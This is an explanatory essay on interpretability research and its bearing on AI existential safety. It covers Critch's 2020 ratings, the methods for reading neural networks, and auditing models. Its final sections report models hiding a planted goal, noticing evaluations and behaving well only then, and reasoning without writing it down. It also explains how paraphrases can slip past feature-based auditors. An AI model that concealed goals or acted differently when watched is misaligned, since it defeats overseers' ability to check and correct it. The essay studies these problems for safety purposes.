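# Interpretability in machine learning and its relevance to AI existential safety

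## Why did Critch rate interpretability so highly in 2020?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the reasoning and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Some researchers build tools for inspecting existing systems, and others design systems simple enough to follow from the start. Many want better products or science. A smaller group works on interpretability because they think advanced AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and that people will manage the danger better if they know what AI systems are doing.

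Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, put numbers on that second motive in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published on 19 November 2020. He scored each of ten research areas out of ten for how much it might help existential safety. Interpretability and one other area got 8, the highest score he gave. His reasons concern companies, regulators and governments more than the inside of any particular machine.

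### Why neural networks are hard to read

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units called neurons, after a loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is a constant that the network also learns. The numbers a network computes this way are its activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed once training ends.

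During training, when the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the mistake smaller, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose first layers come to detect edges and whose deeper layers come to detect faces, though no programmer wrote a rule for either.

Anyone with a language model's weights can check every step of its arithmetic, but this explains little about why the model behaves as it does. A model carries out billions of computations for each word it writes, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies encoded in them "arrive inscrutable" to the developers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Anthropic's earlier admission that its researchers understood exactly what each neuron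 calculates, but not why those calculations lead to the behaviour they saw. As of July 2026, *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reported that there was still no systematic mathematical account of how large networks form internal concepts.

People cannot make up for this by imagining themselves in the network's place, as they do with one another. One well-known image classifier, which got 78% of a standard test set right, labelled a toy turtle a rifle from almost every angle because researchers had designed the toy to fool it. Another network misclassified 68% of its test images after researchers changed one well-chosen pixel in each. Critch and Krueger (2020) give both examples in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* and conclude that if a network fails in ways that surprise us, our own picture of what it can do is unreliable too.

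### The ten scores

ARCHES, which Critch wrote with David Krueger of the Université de Montréal, appeared in June 2020. It describes 29 research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI, and explicitly does not rank them. Critch did the ranking in a post five months later. He had spent two years on the report, and he wrote the post with what he called "essentially zero deference" to other researchers' judgement. He warned that the scores were "entirely subjective".

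Critch's ratings are hard to understand without the distinction he insisted on between AI existential safety and alignment. He defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks to humanity as grave as extinction. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Writers on the forums where he published often treated the two as near-synonyms. About half his motivation for the post was concern that progress on alignment would not be enough for existential safety.

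Critch objects that alignment research usually studies one person and one AI system, a situation he thinks will not last. In ARCHES, he and Krueger argued that once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may fall out over how to use it. The creators will also have an incentive to sell copies, and rival groups will have an incentive to build their own. Many people would soon be running many systems that affect one another. Critch and Krueger cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of competing traders' algorithms, as an example of what can go wrong. They also found a reason for optimism in the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. ARCHES did not settle which precedent was the better guide.

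Critch was less neutral when writing alone. Replying to a comment on his post, he put "the plurality" of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. In another reply, he attributed most of his probability of extinction from advanced AI to failures at the scale of society. His scores follow that view fairly closely.

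| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness to existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making AI reasoning understandable to people | 8/10 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions answerable for what AI systems do | 8/10 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7/10 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6/10 |
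| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage while doing a task | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | The mathematics of agents and their decisions | 3/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Several AI agents learning together by trial and error | 2/10 |
| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | 1/10 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with situations unlike the training data | 1/10 |

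Companies need the two lowest-rated areas anyway, so Critch expected progress in them mostly to bring products to market sooner, which would leave society less time to agree on treaties. He scored net effects, including harmful uses, so a low score can mean either that an area has little effect or that its benefits and dangers offset each other. The commenter Raemon, who was surprised by the 3 for agent foundations, wished the table had distinguished these cases.

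Besides helpfulness, Critch scored interpretability on educational value, or how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would gain by learning about the area. He gave it 6/10. For neglect, he gave it 8/10 in 2015 and 6/10 in 2020, and forecast 2/10 for 2030. Neglect compares the technical progress an area has made with the progress he thinks it needs, so a popular field can still score high. The predicted four-point fall from 2020 to 2030 tied with multi-agent reinforcement learning as the steepest for any area.

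### What he meant by "interpretable"

Critch noted that authors use "transparent", "explainable" and "interpretable" loosely, and proposed separate definitions. A system is *transparent* if users or developers can easily observe and track the important parameters of its internal state. It is *explainable* if someone can produce useful explanations of its reasoning after the fact. It is *interpretable*, in his narrower sense, if its reasoning is structured so that it yields accurate, readable explanations without additional engineering. A short list of if-then rules for estimating a patient's stroke risk would qualify, while a neural network that comes with a separate program for explaining its outputs would be explainable at best.

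He credited this narrower notion to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote or co-wrote four of the seven papers he named as exemplars. One presents a stroke prediction model built from rules. Another, from 2019, argues that when the stakes are high, people should use a model they can understand from the start instead of trying to explain a black box. Two others, one by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim and one by Zachary Lipton, are about what interpretability should mean. The last, from Chris Olah's group, is about looking inside neural networks that were not designed to be readable, the line of work that grew into mechanistic interpretability.

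The balance affects how far his rating applies to later systems. Large language models are not interpretable in Critch's narrower sense, since every explanation of them takes further engineering. Interpretability research can help with such models only if its explanations accurately describe what the network computes. ARCHES warns that some systems of the time produced fluent explanations in plain language that did not always match the procedure behind the decision. Critch and Krueger wrote that training a system to make its explanations convincing in effect trains it to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

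### How understanding could reduce the risk

Critch thought interpretability helped "in a fairly direct way", and he named three routes.

The most straightforward benefit of interpretability is that developers would misjudge their own systems less often. ARCHES describes how a team could make a bad misjudgement by releasing a system without realising that people will be unable to stop its effects on the world, or that its behaviour is incompatible with human survival. Such a team needs to know what it has built before release, because afterwards the system may be making decisions too quickly for anyone to supervise them all.

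Interpretability could also make systems and their designers accountable earlier. Critch and Krueger compared interpretability to the tax records that businesses must keep, which make it at least somewhat harder to spend company money on crime. If an AI system left a similar internal record, inspectors might notice an undesirable pattern of reasoning before it led to harmful action. Critch said only that accountability might "perhaps" arrive before any large-scale damage.

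The remaining route is cooperation between rivals, which Critch suspected would prove the most important. Institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to each other. Suppose two states each run much of their defence planning through AI systems. Neither can tell what the other's systems would do in a crisis, so neither has much reason to trust a treaty that restrains them. If each could examine the other's systems, an agreement would be easier to reach and to police. Critch drew support for this from game theory papers on players who are partly transparent to one another, but in 2020 it was the most speculative of his claims. Developers already had working tools for visualising parts of a network, but nobody had used one to verify a treaty.

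This helps explain why Critch rated interpretability above every other area concerning one person and one system, a category he distrusted. His reasons appear in an exchange with Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who suggested that once a single system can serve a single person, existing institutions such as firms, markets and democracies could take over much of the remaining work. Critch answered that strengthening everyone's individual agency does not automatically make society healthier, and that AI systems also need a certain structure to fit into society, which includes being transparent and "legibly fair". Without that structure, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing and whom they favoured.

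### Making a demand hard to dismiss

The three routes rest on a theory about how technical research influences politics. Critch uses the term *governance demand* for social or political pressure on AI to have, or avoid, some effect on society. For example, people may demand that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. His example from 2020 was Twitter's decision to keep its civic integrity policy, which he saw as a response to pressure from the company's staff and the public.

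Legislators and professional bodies seldom impose a requirement that looks impossible to meet, so a company that dislikes a proposed rule can object that nobody knows how to comply. That objection will probably succeed if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but it is much weaker if the technique is one year away or already published. It is weaker still once one company complies, which shows that compliance is possible. Critch calls this process legitimising a demand. He considered it the most important contribution a computer scientist could make to existential safety, provided researchers do not exaggerate how complete their solutions are. Interpretability fitted this theory well because he thought the demand for it already existed.

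Daniel Filan, another commenter, objected that many governance demands are bad, since regulation can protect established firms from newcomers or reflect the views of people who know little about the activity they are regulating. Critch defended even imperfect rules such as the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. He valued it because it had settled that governments would regulate how technology companies use data, and legislators could now improve the details without reopening that question. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should work on demands that are in fact legitimate. The commenter William_S asked for more concrete examples of future demands that a lack of research would delay, but Critch did not give any in the thread.

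Critch's 8 for interpretability is also in tension with his 1 for robustness. He scored robustness low because he thought companies release a product once it reaches a certain level of reliability, so better methods mainly move the release date forward. (Christiano doubted this, because if companies weigh reliability against speed, better methods should also make the released product more reliable.) But Critch expected interpretability to speed up companies' development work too, and to become "a crucial bottleneck" for new products at many of them, which is why he forecast so little neglect by 2030. ARCHES had already described the danger that tools for understanding AI could let engineers build far more complex systems than they otherwise could, and then fail on the most powerful ones.

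Critch did not address the tension directly, but his argument suggests an answer. A more robust product mostly benefits the company that sells it and its users, while a more interpretable one can also help a regulator or foreign government check it. The high score therefore depends on outsiders getting access and using it. Critch seems to have recognized this weakness. He wrote that he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if all the work came to serve commercial or military aims, and in 2024 he extended this caution to technical safety research in general. In 2020 he still called the field a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move".

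Critch gave interpretability a 6 for educational value because some of the research had shown, to his surprise, that a model can remain interpretable without losing much performance. People who learn this may reasonably ask for more openness from institutions that rely on AI than they would have thought practical before.

### Holtman: audits work already

Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that makes medical equipment, accepted Critch's principle for choosing research topics but reached a different conclusion. Companies that sell medical devices, including diagnostic devices with AI in them, must document every step of development and quality assurance. Regulators audit the documents and can keep a product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same regime on developers of powerful AI tomorrow, and that "no technical innovation would be necessary". He ranked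 interpretability lower, along with fairness and accountability, because the lack of it was not what held oversight back. He would have ranked areas with no low-tech substitute higher, such as corrigibility, which is research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down.

Critch never replied, but a passage in his post supports Holtman. In the section on accountability, Critch contrasts AI companies with pharmaceutical companies, which need certification before they may develop synthetic viruses, must follow standard safety protocols and undergo third-party audits. These are ordinary administrative measures, so missing technology does look like an unconvincing explanation for why AI companies faced so little oversight in 2020.

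Later opinion among people who work on AI risk has moved in Holtman's direction. A 2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, cites an estimate from the AI safety group Redwood Research that the risk of an AI takeover falls from about 45% with little political will to about 7% with a great deal. The figures were tentative, and the forecaster has since estimated a smaller drop. The essay also attributes part of the drop to political will giving people more time to apply technical safety work, so the research is still needed even on this estimate.

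Holtman's argument is weaker on what an audit can find. A paper trail records what the developers did. For a conventional device, that covers most of what matters, and regulators can check the rest by testing the device on patients whose diagnosis they know. But developers can document all of a neural network's training and still not know what it learned. Testing will not always reveal this either. As Critch and Krueger remark, nobody wants to find out by experiment whether a system would overthrow human society, and a capable system might conceal its abilities from the people assessing it.

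An experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of what looking inside a model can add. Researchers trained a version of the company's model Claude to pursue a hidden goal, catering to the biases of the automated scorers used in training. The model was reluctant to disclose the goal when asked directly, but interpretability tools revealed internal features that corresponded to it. This supports Critch's view, though less than it first appears to, because the researchers had planted the goal themselves and an auditor with full access to the training records could have found it there. Interpretability worked better than questioning, but the experiment could not test whether it would also work better than a thorough audit of Holtman's kind.

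### Shah: the technical problems may be the harder ones

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, liked it but disagreed about priorities. As he understood it, Critch believed that commercial incentives would mostly take care of preference learning and robustness, while governance would be much harder. Shah put the risk of an existentially bad alignment failure at 10% if nobody intervened for the sake of the long-term future, and said the figure was that low largely because the incentives are strong. He added that he and Critch might agree about incentives but differ over whether society's default ways of governing technology would cope with AI, about which Shah was "a lot more optimistic".

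Shah also argued from Critch's own premises. Most governance demands, he wrote, will ask that AI systems satisfy some property that people can describe only vaguely, such as fairness. To meet such a demand, developers must work out which behaviour counts as fair, train the system to behave that way and ensure that it still does so in unfamiliar situations. The last two steps are close to preference learning and robustness, the two areas Critch rated lowest. If research earns credit for showing that a demand can be met, it is hard to see why these areas should get 1/10.

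I find no good answer to this in Critch's post beyond his claim that companies would do the work regardless. Redwood Research's takeover estimate does not settle the matter either. It makes political conditions look decisive, which supports Critch's view, but a takeover is itself a case of AI systems doing what nobody wants, which is the failure that worries Shah. The dispute matters less for interpretability than for most areas on the list, because Shah's argument is a reason to rate the lowest areas higher, not to move interpretability down from the top. If ordinary governance turned out to be adequate, computational social choice would lose much of its appeal, but developers would still need to know what they had built.

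## How do researchers read what happens inside a neural network?

Rudin's models, which shaped Critch's idea of interpretability, are simple by design. Most of the work relevant to existential safety now studies already-trained networks, because nobody has built an inherently interpretable model that can do what a large language model does. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations, and test the explanation by intervening on those computations.

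Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks before the field had a name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, though nobody had trained them to. At the time, researchers mostly looked at neurons one by one and reported what each seemed to do.

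### Circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying the connections as well. This work at OpenAI examined InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and argued that the weights between neurons contain "meaningful algorithms". A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a neuron that detects cars might have strong positive weights from one neuron that detects windows in the upper part of a picture and another that detects wheels in the lower part. Those three neurons and the weights between them form a small circuit, whose algorithm is to detect a car where windows appear above wheels.

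*Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, explains that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, researchers would have a path to reverse engineering a whole network. The researchers already knew that some neurons were not meaningful.

An explanation of a circuit can be plausible but wrong, so researchers test it by interfering with the network. In *ablation*, they switch off part of the network, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. If the wheel neuron is part of the car circuit, switching it off should make the car neuron respond less to photographs of cars but hardly change unrelated outputs. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

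Neither test is conclusive. Removing a part that a network normally uses may change nothing if the network has a backup route. Patching can have the opposite problem and make a part seem important when the network does not normally use it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* with a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. In it, one component of the activations correlates with a concept but has no connection to the output, while another affects the output but is normally dormant. Patching along a direction that mixes the two carries the concept's signal into the dormant component and changes the answer. The experiment appears to succeed, but only because the patch opened a path that the network was not using.

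### Superposition

The best-known obstacle to the Circuits programme was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron with several seemingly unrelated triggers *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. (A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's reasoning, that the model's activations represent.) *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* rightly distinguishes superposition, a theory about how the network stores information, from the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe.

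The theory is easiest to see with three features in a layer of only two neurons. Give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others:

a = (1, 0), b = (−½, √3/2), c = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. If only feature a is active, with strength 1, the layer's activations are (1, 0). We can read the features back by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction, which gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative numbers to zero. This gives the correct feature values, 1, 0 and 0.

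If a and b are both active with strength 1, the activations are a + b = (½, √3/2), and the three dot products are ½, ½ and −1. Setting the negative one to zero leaves readings of ½ for a and b, half their true strength. If the third feature is also active at strength 1, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. The code therefore works only when few features are active at once. That condition is plausible for language, since most topics are absent from most sentences. A layer with thousands of dimensions also has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, which interfere much less than these three.

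The example also shows why single neurons would be hard to read. The first neuron responds positively to a and negatively to both b and c, so no short label describes it. If networks store information this way, researchers should look for the directions rather than individual neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns them by rewriting the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers run the model on a great deal of text, record the activations at one layer, and train the SAE on the recordings. For a list of activations x, the encoder computes

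f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This is the same procedure as in the example, dot products followed by zeroing, except that training has to find the directions in Wₑ and the constants in bₑ. The list f is much longer than x, and each of its entries gives the strength of one feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction belonging to one feature, so x′ is a sum of directions, weighted by how active each feature is, plus a constant. Training minimises

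L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term drives most entries of f to zero, which leaves a short list of active features for any one input. The loss does not take into account what a feature means, so a person or another language model labels each feature later by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they have in common.

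The penalty also shrinks the features it keeps, so later designs often fix the number of active features instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of one such design on artificial data with 128 known features. It recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it kept 50. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so a poor choice of number is harder to detect.

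In 2023 researchers were still applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to very small models. In May 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of the features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.

### From features to circuits in language models

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the *residual stream*. Each layer adds to these numbers twice. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token on its own. To trace a circuit, researchers need to know what the MLPs do to the features, but an SAE only describes activations at one point. So they train a *transcoder*, which resembles an SAE but learns to produce the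 MLP's output from its input. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, they can follow which features raise or lower which others, from the prompt to the answer.

Anthropic published circuits of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and combined them with features about capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This experiment applied the patching test from the Circuits work to a reasoning step that did not appear in the model's output. Anthropic also reported that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort.

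### What goes wrong with dictionaries

Some features in a dictionary are *dead*, meaning they are never active on any text the researchers try. About 65% of the features in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary were dead. Dead features waste computing power but do not mislead anyone.

Splitting and absorption are more troublesome. In *splitting*, a concept that people regard as one thing is divided among several features, so watching one of them shows only part of the concept. In *absorption*, a specialised feature takes over part of the work of a general one. A dictionary might have a feature for "begins with S" that doesn't activate on the word "short", because the feature for "short" already carries that information. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature is no evidence that the information is absent. By that reasoning, an auditor can't clear a model just because its "deception"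 feature never activated.

Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and changed only the random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the runs shared only around 30% of their features. This suggests that a dictionary is one of several possible descriptions of the concepts a model uses, because training should find roughly the same list each time if there were only one correct list. Such a description may still be useful.

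In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They compare this to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions, because the standard statistics of the time did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. A researcher who finds an interpretable feature should at least check that the same method does not find equally good ones in an untrained model.

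### How far the stand-in can drift from the model

Researchers who read features from an SAE or a transcoder are studying an approximation of the model. Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 about explanations that do not match the procedure behind a decision, and for these tools that problem can be studied mathematically. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked how badly the approximation can fail when someone merely rewords the input.

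Researchers first reworded sentences for GPT-2 and four other small open models, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, between 11 and 18 of the 20 features remained, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, between 5 and 14 remained. In one case, the original sentence activated features related to growing a pathogen, while a close paraphrase activated features related to workplace culture. An auditor relying on these features would have blocked the original and allowed the paraphrase.

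Ladner and Althoff then proved limits on the error. For each layer they took the region of activation space that encloses a sentence and its reworded versions, and used verification software to find a number δ such that

‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the region

In other words, no number in the SAE's copy is off by more than δ, even for versions of the sentence that nobody tested. The software guarantees an upper bound on the worst error, and deliberate attacks on the SAE give a lower bound. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the upper bound was below 1, roughly the size of the change that rewording made to the model's own activations. Both bounds rose in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features still mean much at those levels. Because the lower bound also rose, a loose proof cannot fully explain the increase in the upper bound.

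These results do not prove that mechanistic explanation is impossible, because the guarantees cover only particular sentences, particular stand-ins and models of at most about two billion parameters. Ladner and Althoff had to construct the region separately at each layer, since no verifier can yet follow a set of inputs through an entire language model. Some of the instability comes from the model itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of the cases where a single word was replaced with a synonym. The stand-in can also be improved, since the guaranteed error fell by about 90% when they retrained GPT-2's SAE on whole regions instead of single points. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that rewording would leave them in place.

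### Probes and steering

Two simpler tools do without a dictionary. A *probe* is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents the truth of a statement, a researcher collects activations on statements known to be true or false and fits

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Fitting w and b takes very little computing power, and afterwards the probe can run alongside the model.

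If a probe works on examples it has not seen, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information. For instance, a translation model's activations may reveal how long a sentence is without that affecting any word of the translation. Researchers can establish whether the information has a causal effect only by intervening on the model. A probe meant to detect truth may also detect style or subject instead, if the true and false statements in its training set differ in those ways.

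*Steering* is such an intervention. The researcher picks a direction v and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

x_new = x + αv

Researchers often set v to the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. They can also use a feature from an SAE. When Anthropic's researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

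A plain average of activations often works better than a feature learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) that steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Averages of raw activations scored 84.5 on a scale that combines use of the right language with relevance, compared with 42.3 for averages of SAE features. The two methods acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the entire gap. SAEs are still useful for discovery, because researchers can only make a probe or a steering direction for a property somebody has already thought of.

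### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, announced that he had changed his mind about why the early work got stuck. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames flaws in the network's architecture, which made its late layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later architectural improvements. Between 99% and 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

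Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. He found instead that the neurons in smaller networks covered coarser concepts, such as a single neuron covering all kinds of cars. This is his best evidence, though it comes from image models.

Cammarata offers preliminary audits of language models. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He acknowledges that the new figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron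 first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata considers this one job that grew, but a stricter judge could count two or three.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises strong objections to the essay, which *MIT Technology Review* reported. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026)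 reports that he also thought Cammarata was stretching the word "readable". Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

Goodfire's technical results followed on 10 November and partly answer Potts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. This test was easier because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom touches on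 a neuron's subject. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

The findings above all came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This gives some support to Hilton's objection, because even good labels for 286,000 neurons would not explain how those neurons jointly produce the next word.

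*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also supports Cammarata on the narrower question. It examines both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both on a question about a password-cracking program and on one about the Gospels, so it looks polysemantic only when judged by what makes it fire. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, though most of these had some recognisable connection with the fact.

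The two camps may partly be describing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that compressing information is much more necessary in the residual stream than in MLP neurons, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while researchers still need SAEs or something like them for the residual stream.

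Neurons are attractive in practice because they belong to the model, so an auditor who reads them does not have to worry about whether a separately trained stand-in is faithful. This removes the problem that Ladner and Althoff measured, but the auditor must still work out how thousands of parts combine. Early results are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

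## Can interpretability show whether an AI system is dangerous?

Chris Olah, whose group at OpenAI began the Circuits work, thought developers could use interpretability to examine what a model had learned before releasing it. If it had learned something dangerous, they could throw it away and train another. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which another researcher wrote in 2019 after long exchanges with him, compares this to a mulligan, the free second shot that golfers sometimes allow each other.

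Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example by making it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher then had to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Olah wanted tools that would find such problems reliably.

The hope depended on the model not trying to deceive the tools. Olah also guessed that the concepts inside models would become clearer until the models reached roughly human-level performance, and more alien after that. If so, the tools would work least well on models beyond that level, which most need inspecting.

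### Why testing behaviour may not be enough

Developers can also run many tests on a model and watch how it behaves. This finds most faults but is poor at detecting deceit, because a deceptive model would behave well during the tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares testing for deceit this way to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

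A model can defeat a test without an elaborate plan if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and then chose the most ethical action to pass.

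Developers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But models increasingly reason without writing anything down. As Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

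Anthropic has found unwritten thoughts of this kind in at least one commercial model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. The first copy describes an activation in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from only that description. Both copies receive a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The result resembles a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with sentences in place of a list of features. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

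The training rewards a good reconstruction but does not directly require the sentences to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This matters for Holtman's argument that governments can rely on documents, because an outside auditor may not get them.

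Tests can mislead people about a model's knowledge as well as its intentions. Some developers use *unlearning*, further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of open models before and after unlearning intended to make them forget material useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model treated this way would do badly on an exam about hacking while still containing the facts.

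### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic did not accept the 0% result. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they reran the alignment tests while subtracting this direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%.

The true rate could be higher than 8%, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, so some of its good behaviour may still have been a response to the test. The rate could also be lower, because pushing a model's activations away from their normal values can itself cause bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of these experiments. Still, the result gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the original score before it released the model,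 as Olah had hoped.

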